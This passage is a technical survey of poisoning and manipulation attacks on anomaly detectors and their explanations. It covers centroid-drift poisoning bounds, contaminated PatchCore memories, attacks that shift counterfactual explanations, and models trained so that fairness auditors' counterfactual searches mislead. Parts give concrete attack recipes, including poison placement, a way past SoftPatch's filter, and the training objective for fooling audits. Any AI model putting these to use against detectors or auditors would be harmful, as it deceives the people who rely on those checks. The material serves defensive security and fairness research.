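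The attacker knows the algorithm and the data but can only add cases, and the detector learns only from cases within r of the centroid. The best choice is to put each new case right at the edge of the normal region, in the direction of the intrusion. It counts for 1/n of the mean, so it moves the centroid by r/n. Kloft and Laskov measure the total displacement D in radii. How D grows depends on which case leaves the window when a new one arrives:

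| Update rule | What leaves the window | Displacement after i attack cases |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | Nothing | At most ln(1 + i/n) |
| Average-out | One case's worth of the current mean | i/n |
| Random-out | A random case | i/n on average |
| Oldest-out | The oldest case | Essentially i/n |
| Nearest-out | The stored case closest to the new one | No formula, but linear in simulations |

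If the detector never discards old cases, each new case moves the centroid less than the one before, and the attack soon requires a very large number of cases. Starting from 1,000 cases, moving the centroid by three radii takes about 19,100 attack cases, compared with 3,000 under average-out. But the detector also adapts more and more slowly to genuine changes.

Nearest-out is also vulnerable, although it looks safer than the other window rules because a new false case often replaces an earlier false one. The attacker can avoid this waste by calculating, for each stored case, the most useful position from which a new case would replace it. In simulations with 100 stored cases, the displacement still grew linearly, and it grew faster in more dimensions. On recorded web traffic with 250 stored requests, the attacker needed to add at most about 35% as many requests to get any one of 20 real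 exploits accepted.

### Limiting the attacker's share

These results assume that the attacker supplies every new case. If the attacker supplies only a share ν, the honest cases pull the centroid back. On average, each arrival pushes it forward by ν/n radii and pulls it back by (1 − ν)D/n. The two balance at D = ν/(1 − ν). Kloft and Laskov prove that under average-out the expected displacement after i arrivals is

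E(Dᵢ) = ν/(1 − ν) · [1 − (1 − (1 − ν)/n)ⁱ],

which stays below that value however long the attack lasts.

One of the exploits tested, against a Microsoft web server, lay 0.179 radii outside the normal region. With a window of 1,000 requests and full control of the traffic, the attacker needs 179 requests. With 10% of the traffic, the expected displacement never exceeds 0.111 radii, so the attack should fail. With 16%, the limit rises to 0.190 radii, and the formula gives about 3,340 arrivals, about 535 of them from the attacker. The critical share is 0.179/1.179, or 15.2%, which agrees well with the simulation, where the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. Across the 20 exploits, the critical shares ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%, which is a lot of traffic on a busy website but perhaps not on a quiet internal network.

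The formula assumes that the detector learns from every honest case, but as the centroid moves, some honest cases fall outside the normal region and stop pulling the centroid back. Kloft and Laskov add a second safeguard that stops updates and returns the detector to a safe earlier state if the false-alarm rate exceeds a limit α. With α at 0.5%, the bound for an attacker with 10% of the traffic is 0.117, only slightly above the original 0.111.

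The same bounds show that a centroid used as a reference is hard to falsify. The original pool of the small detector has its centroid at about (2, 1), so the contrast for (8, 1) would be (6, 0). With r = 3.5, an attacker with 10% of the traffic could expect to move the centroid by at most 0.39, which is too little to change which entry is larger. Making login time the larger entry requires a move of about 4.2, or 1.2 radii, which by the formula takes about 55% of the traffic. Falsifying the nearest-case explanation took only two insertions. If there are several normal modes, though, the centroid can lie between them, a drawback it shares with any averaged reference.

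### How PatchCore selects its memory

Factory inspection systems learn from images of good products, but an image of a defective one can easily slip in. *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Roth, Pemula and colleagues, 2021) introduced PatchCore, a detector that uses a pretrained network to describe each small patch of the training images as a list of numbers. PatchCore stores these descriptions as its record of what is normal. To score a new image, it measures the distance from each patch to the nearest stored patch and takes the largest distance, with some reweighting. The matched patch would be a natural reference to show an inspector, since it comes from a product that is supposed to be good.

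A few hundred training images yield some 200,000 patches, so PatchCore keeps only a subset, often 1%. It looks for the subset C of the full memory M that minimises the largest gap,

max over m in M of (min over c in C of ‖m − c‖).

Finding the best subset is NP-hard, so PatchCore uses a greedy approximation called farthest-first selection, which repeatedly adds the patch farthest from everything selected so far. This works very well on clean data. With 1% of the patches, the AUROC on MVTec AD, a standard set of product images, was 99.0%, compared with 99.1% for 25% of them. (AUROC is the probability that a defective image scores higher than a normal one.)

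On contaminated data, the same rule favours false cases because they tend to be far from everything else. Suppose the small detector can keep only three of its five cases after the two-step attack. Farthest-first selection keeps both false cases and one genuine one, whichever case it starts from. The share of false cases rises from 40% to 67%, and the detector no longer has five neighbours from which to take a median.

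Chae, Wang and Qin (2026), in *What Memory Composition Does Not Tell Us About Anomaly Detection*, measured this effect on real images. Using two datasets and two networks, they added defective images until these made up about 5% of the training data. In a memory holding 1% of the patches, defect patches were on average 16 to 41 times as common as in the full set. In the most extreme run, the memory included about 44% of all defect patches. Random selection left their share unchanged, and farthest-first selection within each image separately raised it only about threefold. Most of the effect therefore comes from selecting among patches from all images together.

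This experiment simulated accidental contamination, since nobody chose the defects for their effect on the memory. A deliberate attacker could do better by supplying patches that look like nothing else in the data. Entries that survive the selection are also more likely to be used. Roth and colleagues found that test images used less than 30% of the entries in a full memory, but nearly 95% of those in a memory reduced to 1% of its original size.

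PatchCore raises the anomaly score when the matched entry is itself far from its neighbours, so a match with a lone false patch does less to hide a defect. The nearest entry stays the same, however, so the inspector would still see the false patch as the reference.

### Filtering the memory

*SoftPatch* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) filters the patches before the selection. It compares each patch with patches at the same position in other images and gives it an outlier score based on how sparse its surroundings are. It removes the 15% of patches with the highest scores and stores the scores of the rest as weights. At test time, it multiplies the distance to the nearest entry by that entry's weight, so a match with a suspicious entry counts for less. Filtering by patch makes sense because most of a defective product is fine and those parts remain usable.

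They tested the method with 10% contamination, in two ways:

| Test | PatchCore AUROC | SoftPatch AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stored defective images left out of the test set | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| The same defective images also in the test set | 0.683 | 0.982 |

In the first test, contamination did almost no harm, even without filtering. Jiang and colleagues explain that defects in this dataset look very different from one another, so a stored defect is rarely the nearest match for a new one. In the second test, PatchCore did badly because the memory contained copies of many of the defects being tested. Defects that recur in practice will be similar rather than identical, so the harm is probably between these two results.

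Neither test measures what happens to the reference when the alarm stays on. A new defect identical to a stored one scores about zero, so there is no alarm to explain. A defect very different from the stored one matches some other entry. The danger is a new defect close enough to a stored one to have it as its reference but far enough away to be flagged. The inspector would then see the stored defect presented as an example of a good product, while the AUROC could remain high.

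SoftPatch's filter lowers this risk by removing false entries, but its weights don't help, because SoftPatch applies them after it has found the nearest entry. A display could show the weight next to the reference as a warning.

The filter also has an obvious gap that a deliberate attacker could exploit. It judges how sparse a patch's surroundings are from its six nearest neighbours, so a single stray defect stands out. But seven nearly identical false patches at the same position would be one another's nearest neighbours and look like a normal cluster. Jiang and colleagues added defects at random, so they did not test such a group. A successor, *SoftPatch+* (2024), also filters first and then reduces the influence of what remains. According to Chae and colleagues, it combines several outlier scores, which may narrow the gap, but a tight cluster would still be hard to recognise from outlier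 scores alone.

### The cleanest memory is not the best detector

Chae and colleagues tried a different filter, CleanCon, which removes whole images. It checks how well each image's patches can be reconstructed from patches of other training images, and keeps the half of the images that are reconstructed best. PatchCore then selects patches from the remaining images to build a memory of the same size as before. The share of defect patches in the memory fell from 3.7–9.5%, depending on the dataset and network, to at most 0.003%. Pixel-level average precision for locating defects rose by 0.4 to 4.3 points on a scale of 0 to 100.

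Keeping 80% of the images instead of 50% gave better localisation in all 12 comparisons, but let more defect patches back into the memory in 11 of them. An engineer who tunes the memory for detection would therefore choose one that still contains some defect patches, and each of these could serve as a false reference in an explanation. The risk from accidental contamination is small, since these patches made up less than one in 2,000 entries even with 80% of the images. However, that low share is little evidence of safety against an attacker who needs only one well-placed entry.

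Many unusual patches are genuine, which is one reason to keep them. In a companion paper, *What Remains Normal?* (Chae, Wang and Qin, 2026), the same researchers let the memory selection draw on patches that were annotated as normal but came from defective images. Localisation improved from 73.34 to 76.95 with no increase in memory size, and nearly all of the gain came from patches right next to the defects. On leather, these patches were only 0.23% of the candidates but 2.68% of the selected memory.

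Farthest-first selection thus favours rare normal patches as well as false ones, and a filter based on rarity alone would remove both. Removing rare normal patches from the memory could make explanations worse, because the inspector would see a more distant reference and the contrast would overstate how unusual the product is.

### Contaminated data from a water plant

In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem with sensor data from SWaT, a water-treatment testbed on which researchers had staged attacks. They trained 11 detectors on normal readings contaminated with random attack readings, the attack readings closest to the average normal reading, or noise added to normal readings. The contamination ranged from 1% to 10% of the normal data. They measured detection by the F1 score, which combines the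 share of attacks found with the share of alarms that are correct and has a maximum of 1.

Detectors that compare a reading with its neighbours were among the best on clean data and the worst after contamination:

| Detector | F1 on clean data | F1 with 1% random attack readings |
|---|---|---|
| Local Outlier Factor | 0.876 | 0.398 |
| Distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour | 0.848 | 0.335 |
| Angles to the ten nearest neighbours | 0.874 | 0.305 |

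Four detectors that summarise the data more broadly, including principal component analysis (PCA) and a support vector machine, lost at most 0.068 in any condition. Added noise did little harm to any detector at the one strength tested.

The experiment's design probably exaggerates the large losses for neighbour-based detectors. Ozbek and colleagues split the readings at random for these detectors, so readings taken moments apart could be divided between the training and test data. An injected attack reading may therefore nearly duplicate one in the test set, much like the repeated defects in the SoftPatch experiment. They also describe their methods as contamination rather than worst-case poisoning. Even when they chose readings for their similarity to normal data, they used a simple rule rather than searching for the most harmful ones.

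Most of the measured harm is missed attacks, and a missed attack raises no alarm to explain. The results don't show how often the nearest "normal" reference for a still-detected attack would itself have been an attack reading. They suggest this could happen easily, since the injected readings strongly affected the neighbourhoods of real attacks.

Switching to a more robust detector might make a false reference harder to notice. PCA stores no individual cases, so a system that uses it to detect anomalies would have to take the reference from the training data. If those data are contaminated, the explanations can be wrong while the alarms remain reliable, so there would be no missed attacks to prompt an inspection.

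### Correction by human feedback

In *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari, 2026), an operator can correct PatchCore's memory by marking each wrongly classified image as normal or defective. If a flagged product is in fact normal, its patches go into the memory and take effect immediately. A "novelty gate" leaves out patches that the memory already covers. It admits a patch only if its distance to the nearest entry exceeds the median distance for normal patches, measured before the corrections begin.

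Operator corrections are especially useful for a new production line with little data. When the detector started with only ten good images, corrections significantly improved detection for 12 of 15 product types and significantly harmed none. For the types where it had performed meaningfully worse than a detector trained on all the data, corrections closed a median of 66% of the gap. However, these figures are a best case because the simulated operator always gave the right answer.

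Abbas and colleagues point out that a single "normal" label on a defective product can insert up to 784 patches into the memory. The initial memory, built from ten images, has only 78 patches, so patches from that product could make up about 91% of it afterwards. In a mature memory near its limit of 12,000 patches, the share would be about 6.5%. The novelty gate is unlikely to help because it admits patches that are far from those already in memory, as patches showing a defect usually are.

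Removing entries afterwards is harder than adding them. When the simulated operator reported a missed defect, the system deleted the five memory entries closest to that image's most isolated patch, which had almost no effect. Deleting the entries closest to the patch that determined the score instead reduced the AUROC from 0.811 to about 0.55 in a preliminary test, because the detector also used those entries to recognise normal products. This shows that proximity to a missed defect is a poor way to find false entries. It doesn't show that deleting a known false entry would be harmful, because that memory contained only normal patches.

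An attacker could use analyst feedback to get around the admission rule. The rule excluded (7.5, −3) because of its high score, but an analyst who reviews that alarm and marks it as harmless adds it to the pool in one step. A misleading contrast could encourage this mistake. If the first false reference makes (8, 1) look like an employee working odd hours, the analyst may mark that account as normal too, and similar accounts would then raise no alarm. Abbas and colleagues didn't test such an attack, and their planned trial with real operators would measure honest mistakes first.

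For every product type on which the ungated corrections made detection worse, performance on the reviewed images still improved, because the memory now contained those images. An operator watching that figure would believe that the corrections were working. A fixed set of vetted cases that never enters the memory avoids this problem for detection. The same set could also help check explanations, as a second source of references. For the account at (8, 1), the vetted cases give the contrast (5.8, −0.3) and the updated pool gives (0.5, 4). A disagreement this large is a good reason to find out who supplied the newer case.

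## Poisoned training data that moves counterfactuals

A false case in the training data can distort a counterfactual explanation without appearing in it. The counterfactual usually lies just past the boundary between flagged and normal cases, so an attacker who can move the boundary can also move the counterfactual.

Suppose the data has one feature, with a stored anomaly at 0 and a stored normal case at 10. A one-nearest-neighbour classifier puts its boundary halfway between them, at 5, so a case at 0 has a counterfactual distance of 5. A supplier now adds a single case at 5. If it is labelled "anomalous", the boundary moves to 7.5, halfway between the new case and the normal one, and if it is labelled "normal", the boundary moves to 2.5. The case at 0 is still classified as anomalous either way, but the counterfactual shown with it moves to 7.5 or 2.5.

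Running the reference through the model doesn't expose this attack, because the poisoned classifier does require a change of 7.5. The explanation describes the model correctly but is misleading about the clean data. An overstated distance might lead an operator to shut down a machine that needs only a minor adjustment, while an understated one can make an intrusion look like a borderline alarm.

### Detectors trained only on normal data

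To overstate a deviation in this way, the attacker needs false cases labelled "anomalous" in the training data. That may be possible with a fraud detector that learns from confirmed frauds, but most anomaly detectors learn only from cases that are supposed to be normal. Sipple's network does train on anomalous examples, but it generates them itself.

In the small detector, the closest counterfactual of a flagged case with score s is at distance s − 3.5. Adding a case can lower the score but never raise it, so a supplier can only understate the deviation. Adding the single case (4.4, 1) to the pool lowers the score of the account at (8, 1) to 3.6. The account is still flagged, but its closest counterfactual is now (7.9, 1). The contrast shrinks from (2.30, −0.12) to (0.1, 0), as if the account had only slightly too much traffic.

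The new case lies 2.22 from the nearest original one, so it passes even the strict version of the admission rule, which compares new cases only with vetted ones. An explanation that showed the nearest stored case would be less affected here. Its contrast would be (3.6, 0), which still shows a large excess of traffic.

A supplier can also overstate the counterfactual distance when the detector summarises the data. If the detector measures distance to the centroid, the supplier can move the centroid away from the flagged account by adding cases on the opposite side. But the effect is small under Kloft and Laskov's bound. With a radius of 3.5, a supplier who controls 10% of the traffic could expect to raise the counterfactual distance of (8, 1) from 2.5 to at most 2.89.

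Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, note that operators of industrial control systems often retrain neural-network detectors on data collected during operation. This retraining gives attackers opportunities to poison the data. The paper studies poisoning meant to make the detector accept a cyber attack as normal. If an attacker stopped just short of that point, the detector would still flag the cyber attack, but its counterfactual distance would be very small.

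### How the attack chooses its points

Artelt, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Data Poisoning on Counterfactual Explanations*, study the opposite direction, in which poison makes counterfactuals more distant. Their setting is classification, where a person with an unfavourable decision wants to know what to change. The attacker adds training data so that

E[distance after poisoning] > E[distance before poisoning]

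for the targeted cases, while the average distance for all other cases stays about the same. The classifier should also remain accurate, and the new points should look plausible. The target can be one case, a sub-group or everyone with an unfavourable decision.

Their main theorem concerns one-nearest-neighbour classifiers. If x is a training case and x′ is the closest point to it on the decision boundary, adding x′ to the training data with the label of x always increases the counterfactual distance of x. The new case can only enlarge the region of its own class, so no counterfactual gets closer, and the one that was closest no longer works. The theorem assumes that the closest boundary point is unique. If another were equally close, the distance would stay the same until the attacker blocked that one too.

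Artelt and colleagues also show that when poisoning increases the change one case needs to reach a counterfactual, the increase carries over to its neighbours. If two cases are a distance D apart and the first now needs a change of size c, the second needs a change of at least c − D, because otherwise its counterfactual would be less than c away from the first case. For example, if the first case's required change rises from 2 to 4 and the second case is 0.5 away, the second now needs a change of at least 3.5. One well-placed poisoned point can therefore affect many people with similar data.

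The attack repeats these steps n times:

1. Pick a targeted case x, with a preference for cases near the boundary.
2. Compute k different counterfactuals close to x, each given by the change δ that leads to it.
3. For each δ and several factors α between 1 and a limit b, add the point x + αδ to the training data.

The factor α pushes some points beyond the boundary, which can increase the effect. In the one-feature example, α = 1.5 puts the new point at 7.5 and moves the boundary from 5 to 8.75. The attack fails if α is too large. With α = 2.4, the new point lands at 12, past the normal case at 10, and the boundary stays at 5.

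The new points must have the same label as the targeted case. The algorithm as first published gave them the favourable label, which would shorten the distance in the one-feature example. Artelt and colleagues later changed this.

The attacker needs counterfactuals for the model under attack, but these can come from a different method than the one used to explain the model's decisions. A bank that gives applicants counterfactuals also shows them points near its model's decision boundary. The person behind a flagged anomaly rarely sees the explanation, so they would have to estimate the boundary another way.

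### How far the counterfactuals moved

Artelt and colleagues tested the attack on data about credit applications, diabetes patients and crime in US communities, using a linear support vector machine (SVM), a random forest and a neural network as classifiers. They generated the explanations with four methods. The first shows the nearest training case of the other class. DiCE generates several different counterfactuals close to the original, FACE looks for counterfactuals in regions with plenty of data, and a prototype-guided method steers the search towards typical examples of the desired class.

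The table gives the median increase in counterfactual distance when the attack targeted everyone with an unfavourable decision. The percentages are the amounts of poison at which Artelt and colleagues saw a significant increase for each method.

| Classifier | Data | Nearest case, 10% | DiCE, 10% | FACE, 40% | Prototype-guided, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | Credit | 4.94 | 7.59 | −0.91 | 8.33 |
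| Linear SVM | Diabetes | 2.28 | 2.23 | −0.03 | 2.46 |
| Linear SVM | Crime | 9.81 | 9.45 | 15.24 | 14.22 |
| Random forest | Credit | 3.56 | 4.90 | 2.35 | 6.05 |
| Random forest | Diabetes | 0.64 | 0.91 | −0.24 | 1.84 |
| Random forest | Crime | 4.32 | 6.85 | 11.17 | 13.65 |
| Neural network | Credit | 1.06 | 1.93 | 2.36 | 0.38 |
| Neural network | Diabetes | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.60 | 1.24 |
| Neural network | Crime | 5.18 | 6.65 | 11.81 | 9.04 |

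The distance rose in 33 of the 36 combinations. It is the sum of the absolute changes over all features, so datasets with different numbers of features are hard to compare. For the linear SVM with the nearest case, the increase of 4.94 on the credit data averages 0.71 for each of seven features, while the increase of 9.81 on the crime data averages 0.10 for each of 100. The distance rose even with the nearest-case method, which shows only stored cases. Presumably the moved boundary puts some of the closest cases in the wrong class, so the method returns others further away.

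All three decreases occurred with FACE. It also took more poison to affect FACE and the prototype-guided method than the other two methods. Artelt and colleagues suggest that looking for plausible counterfactuals makes explanations more stable, which agrees with the 2021 tests where random noise moved plausible counterfactuals less than the closest ones. But the protection is uneven, since FACE had some of the largest increases on the crime data once the poison share reached 40%.

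These are large amounts of poison. Each training set for the credit data had 800 records, so 10% means at least 80 false ones and 40% at least 320. A supplier who provides a tenth of a company's data could do this, but an outsider with a few accounts probably couldn't. Targeting a single case should take far fewer points. Artelt and colleagues tested single-case targeting only with the neural network on the diabetes data, where it also raised the distance.

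Poisoning was less effective when it targeted one sub-group to widen the gap in counterfactual distance between two protected groups, such as men and women. The gap grew in 35 of 36 combinations, but several increases were close to zero, and DiCE needed 40% poison and the prototype-guided method needed 50%. The groups overlap, so poison aimed at one also raises the distance for similar people in the other. An attacker who wanted to exaggerate the faults of one supplier's pumps would face the same difficulty if other suppliers' pumps behaved similarly.

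The 2026 journal version adds a case study on explaining event detections in water distribution networks, which is much closer to anomaly detection. *Interpretable Event Diagnosis* (2025) describes such explanations, which show operators how the current diagnosis differs from the closest alternative, for example after a leak. The case study is a good reason to take the attack seriously outside credit scoring. But it and the other experiments measure only overstated distances, while detectors trained on normal data are most exposed to understated ones.

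### Lost accuracy and hidden poison

Moving the boundary also changes other verdicts. In the one-feature example, a case at 6 is normal before the attack and anomalous after the boundary moves to 7.5. Artelt and colleagues found that the classifiers performed worse as the amount of poison grew, and that performance fell more when the attack targeted everyone than when it targeted a group or a single case. A company that tests each retrained model on vetted cases therefore has a fair chance of noticing a broad attack but might easily miss a narrow one.

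The poison is hard to find. Artelt and colleagues tried two standard outlier detectors, Local Outlier Factor and Isolation Forest, on the poisoned training data. Isolation Forest splits the data at random and treats cases that are quickly separated from the rest as outliers. Many of the cases the detectors flagged were poison, but they missed most of the poison, finding a smaller share than random guessing at the true poison rate would have. This isn't very surprising, because the attack puts its points close to genuine cases. The journal version also tests data-sanitisation methods and concludes overall that existing defences fail to detect the poison.

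*Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018) reported similar results. It showed that outlier filters catch the points that do the most damage to a linear classifier trained on unfiltered data. Points with flipped labels did less damage but were much harder to detect. An attacker who expects a filter therefore does better with less extreme points.

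Another approach starts from the explanations and looks for the training cases that influenced them. Artelt (2024), in *Who Dunit?*, adapts a method that values each training case by its average effect on a model's accuracy, replacing accuracy with the average counterfactual distance. This requires training many models on different subsets of the data, so he saves time by stopping the training early.

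With a neural network on the diabetes and credit data, removing the most influential cases lowered the average distance, but removing random cases or those that mattered most for accuracy did not. A data audit based only on accuracy can therefore miss the cases that distort explanations.

However, removing the influential cases also reduced accuracy somewhat, and the experiment used ordinary data without planted poison. Genuine cases near the boundary also raise the distance, and deleting them would make the deviations look too small. The method is more useful for deciding which cases a person should check first than for choosing which to delete.

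### Counterfactuals designed to survive model changes

There is a large literature on counterfactuals that stay valid when the model changes. The usual motivation is that a bank may retrain its model while a rejected applicant is still following its advice. Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, list 18 methods for this problem. Four have deterministic guarantees, one of them only for linear models, four have probabilistic guarantees, and the other ten have none. The main approaches are:

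- **Worst-case search.** ROAR finds the counterfactual that does best under the most damaging change to the model's parameters within a fixed bound. It handles non-linear models through a local linear approximation, and has no guarantee.
- **Certified parameter changes.** RNCE accepts a counterfactual only if every network within a small parameter bound gives it the desired class. APΔS samples such networks and gives a probabilistic guarantee.
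- **Stable surroundings.** RobX requires high and steady scores for points around the counterfactual, and otherwise moves it towards a stable training case.
- **Uncertain data.** RBR models the data near the boundary and prepares for the worst distribution within a given distance of that model.
- **Sampled retraining.** BetaRCE retrains the model many times and checks how many of the new models agree.

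*Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on Their Robustness to Model Change* (Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango, 2024) introduced BetaRCE, which calculates a lower bound on the probability that a counterfactual remains valid when the model changes. The user defines which changes to allow, such as new random seeds or altered training data, and BetaRCE samples models with those changes to calculate the bound. With 32 models, a required probability of 0.9 and 95% confidence, the counterfactual must be valid for all 32, because a single failure lowers the bound to about 0.88.

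These methods can protect advice that somebody received before the poisoning. In the one-feature example, a counterfactual with a safety margin of 3 would be at 8 and would still be valid after the boundary moved to 7.5. If the poison is already in the data, the margin is added to the wrong boundary, so the counterfactual is at 10.5 instead of 8, or at 5.5 if the false case is labelled "normal". The error is 2.5 either way, the same as without a margin.

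Even the protection for earlier advice fails if the attacker knows the counterfactual. With a one-nearest-neighbour classifier, the attacker can add an anomalous case at exactly 8, which invalidates the advice despite the margin. Stępka and colleagues accept that no counterfactual can withstand arbitrarily large changes to the model, and this example shows that even a very small change to the data can invalidate one.

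### Which changes they survive

Until recently it was hard to tell which of these methods works best, because researchers had tested each one against different model changes. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) compared six of them with two ordinary methods on four datasets. For each original neural network, the study produced 200 changed versions covering eight kinds of change, including retraining from a new random start, retraining on resampled data, a different architecture, random label errors and small parameter changes.

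The table shows results for a breast cancer dataset and a credit dataset. "Survived" is the share of requests that led to a counterfactual that was valid both before and after the change, averaged over all eight kinds. "Distance" is the average change per feature, relative to that feature's typical spread.

| Method | Breast cancer: survived | Breast cancer: distance | Credit: survived | Credit: distance |
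|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary optimised counterfactual | 67.8% | 1.16 | 52.0% | 0.44 |
| Nearest stored case | 94.8% | 1.55 | 83.1% | 0.86 |
| RBR | 77.1% | 1.10 | 65.2% | 0.49 |
| ROAR | 94.6% | 1.23 | 86.2% | 0.48 |
| APΔS | 53.1% | 0.69 | 93.8% | 0.36 |
| BetaRCE | 97.0% | 1.86 | 97.7% | 0.92 |
| RNCE | 98.5% | 1.57 | 99.2% | 0.95 |
| RobX, moderate threshold | 99.9% | 1.92 | 100.0% | 0.96 |
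| RobX, strict threshold | 100.0% | 2.62 | 100.0% | 1.37 |

The ranking depended on how the model changed. On the breast cancer data, 94% of APΔS's valid counterfactuals survived small parameter changes, but only 11% survived retraining from a new random start. Its guarantee covers only small parameter changes. These were the mildest kind, altering 0.95% of the networks' predictions on average, compared with 4.92% for retraining on resampled data.

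When Kostrzewa and Zięba widened the guarantee by setting the parameter bound high enough to cover separately trained networks, APΔS found no counterfactual for any of the cases they tried. Two networks can make nearly the same predictions with very different parameters, so a bound on parameters is of little use for predicting what a retrained model will do.

RNCE's guarantee also covers only small parameter changes, yet its counterfactuals remained valid in nearly every test. Kostrzewa and Zięba attribute this to how they retrained the networks, and warn that other retraining procedures could invalidate many of the same counterfactuals without contradicting the guarantee.

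*Generally-Occurring Model Change for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Xu and Wu, 2024) compares guarantees that assume limits on changes in the model's scores instead of its parameters. One earlier guarantee assumes that, on average over possible updates, the new model gives each point the same score as the old one. Poisoning violates this assumption because it pushes the scores near the target in one direction.

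Xu and Wu drop that assumption. They require only that the expected difference between the old and new scores has a root mean square of at most δ over the data. Their theorem's lower bound on the new score at the counterfactual is the old model's average score at nearby sample points minus several penalties. One of these penalties is at least δκ, where κ grows as the data around the counterfactual become sparser. If the sample points are ordinary data from a neighbourhood that contains a share p of all cases, κ is 1/√p.

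This makes the guarantee weak in the cases that matter for anomaly explanations. In Kostrzewa and Zięba's experiment, retraining on resampled data changed the scores by 0.039 on average, so δ would have to be at least that large. For a neighbourhood with 0.1% of the data, κ is then about 32 and the penalty exceeds 1, so the theorem gives no guarantee for scores that run from 0 to 1.

RobX had the best results, but its counterfactuals were also among the most distant. On the credit data, they were 2.2 times as far away as ordinary ones with the moderate threshold and 3.1 times with the strict one. An applicant may accept the greater distance in return for reliable advice. But an analyst who uses the distance to measure how abnormal a case is would greatly overestimate the abnormality, even though nobody has attacked the system.

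None of the eight changes was an attack. The closest was random label errors in up to 10% of the training cases, which are a weaker test than errors an attacker chooses.

### Leaving out one supplier at a time

Testing a counterfactual on several models may still help against understatement. Suppose the system trains one model on all the data and others that each leave out one supplier's data, and accepts a counterfactual only if every model classifies it as normal. In the one-feature example, a false normal case at 5 from one supplier moves the full model's boundary to 2.5. The model trained without that supplier's data still has its boundary at 5, so the counterfactual has to go to 5, where it was before the attack.

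The small detector gives the same result. Without the supplier of (4.4, 1), the closest counterfactual of (8, 1) is again (5.70, 1.12), which is normal with or without the false case. The contrast returns to (2.30, −0.12). All the models have to agree, because only one of them excludes the poison and that model would lose a majority vote.

The rule doesn't prevent overstatement. If the false case at 5 is labelled "anomalous", the full model still requires a move to 7.5. The rule also fails if the attacker supplies data under two names, and it can cause overstatement even without an attack. If one honest supplier provides all the examples of a normal mode, the model without that supplier treats the whole mode as anomalous, and the explanation has to use a more distant mode. None of the experiments above tested the rule. It seems most promising for detectors trained on normal data from many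 suppliers with similar equipment, where understatement is the main risk and no single supplier is essential.

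## Models trained to return misleading counterfactuals

A model owner can distort counterfactuals without any false data. Many methods search for a counterfactual by following the gradient from the case, and the owner can train the model so that this search stops in the wrong place. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, did this with classifiers. On their credit models, the search returned counterfactuals at similar distances for men and women the model had refused. But if the owner slightly changed a man's data before the search, the search returned a much closer counterfactual.

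The attack targets an auditor who checks whether a model treats two groups equally. Slack and colleagues' auditor passes a model if

|E[d(x, A(x))] for group 1 − E[d(x, A(x))] for group 2| ≤ τ,

where A(x) is the counterfactual that the search returns for a refused case x, d is the distance and τ is the largest acceptable gap. Researchers still compare groups in this way. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) does so for several kinds of credit-scoring model, and warns that manipulated explanations can undermine such audits.

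### Why the search can stop in the wrong place

Suppose a neural-network detector has one feature, traffic, and flags an account at 8. The anomaly score falls steadily as traffic decreases from 8, reaching the threshold at 3. If traffic increases instead, the score rises to a low ridge at 8.2 and then drops to the threshold at 9. The closest counterfactual is therefore at 9, one unit away. But a gradient search starting at 8 follows the falling score down to 3 and reports a distance of 5, provided the penalty weight λ is high enough for the score to outweigh the distance.

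If someone shifts the account to 8.3 before the search, the search starts on the other side of the ridge and ends at 9. This changes the contrast for the original account from 5 to −1, so the account appears to have sent slightly too little data instead of far too much.

Points 3 and 9 are both local minima, where any small step makes the search objective worse, and a ridge separates them. An ordinary network can have such ridges by accident. A model owner can train the network to have one close to every case in a chosen group, whereas an intruder who shifts a case to switch its reference depends on a border that happens to be nearby.

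### The training objective

The owner uses one fixed perturbation δ for the whole favoured group. In Slack and colleagues' illustration, δ changes a male loan applicant's age by half a year. The training has five goals:

- the model classifies the training data accurately;
- the average counterfactual distance is the same for both groups on unchanged data;
- the distance is much shorter for the favoured group after the owner adds δ;
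- δ is small;
- a refused case from the favoured group gets the desired class once δ is added.

Training begins by choosing δ together with a provisional set of network weights θ. It minimises

L(θ) + E[(f(x + δ) − 1)²] + E[d(x, x + δ)],

where L is the ordinary classification loss, f is the predicted probability of the desired class, and the averages run over refused members of the favoured group. This takes 10,000 steps but needs no counterfactuals.

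The owner then fixes δ and trains the weights on the goals that involve the search:

L(θ) + E[d(x, A(x + δ))] + (gap between the groups on unchanged data)².

A constraint keeps the favoured group's average distance with δ below the other group's average distance. This stage took only 15 steps, each requiring new counterfactuals for the training cases.

### Training without access to the search program

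To train on these goals, the owner has to know how the counterfactual moves when the weights change. Calculating this through every step of the search would require access to the search program, which may be unavailable. Slack and colleagues use implicit differentiation instead, which requires only the endpoint of the search and the objective that it minimises,

G(x, x′) = λ(f(x′) − 1)² + d(x, x′).

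At a minimum, the gradient of G with respect to x′ is zero. If the weights change slightly, the counterfactual has to move so that the gradient stays at zero. This determines how it moves:

∂A/∂θ = −[∂²G/∂x′²]⁻¹ · ∂²G/∂θ∂x′.

A small example shows that this works. The case is at x = 0, and the model is f(x′) = θx′ with a single weight θ = 0.5. With λ = 12 and squared distance, G = 12(θx′ − 1)² + x′², which has its minimum at x′ = 1.5. The second derivative in x′ is 8 and the mixed derivative is 12, so the formula gives −12/8 = −1.5. Raising θ by 0.01 should bring the counterfactual closer to x by about 0.015, and solving again with θ = 0.51 gives x′ = 1.485, as predicted.

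An auditor therefore gains little by hiding the program if the objective is public. The formula is only approximate if the search stops before it reaches a minimum. The formula also requires inverting a matrix with one row per feature, which takes little computation for tables with a hundred features. For larger data, Slack and colleagues point to a common approximation that keeps only the matrix's diagonal.

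The owner has to know the objective. Slack and colleagues consider this realistic because audit procedures are often public, citing the standard tests published by the US Environmental Protection Agency. They didn't test whether a model trained against one search method also misleads an auditor who uses another, so an auditor who keeps the choice of method secret may have some protection.

### How much the distances changed

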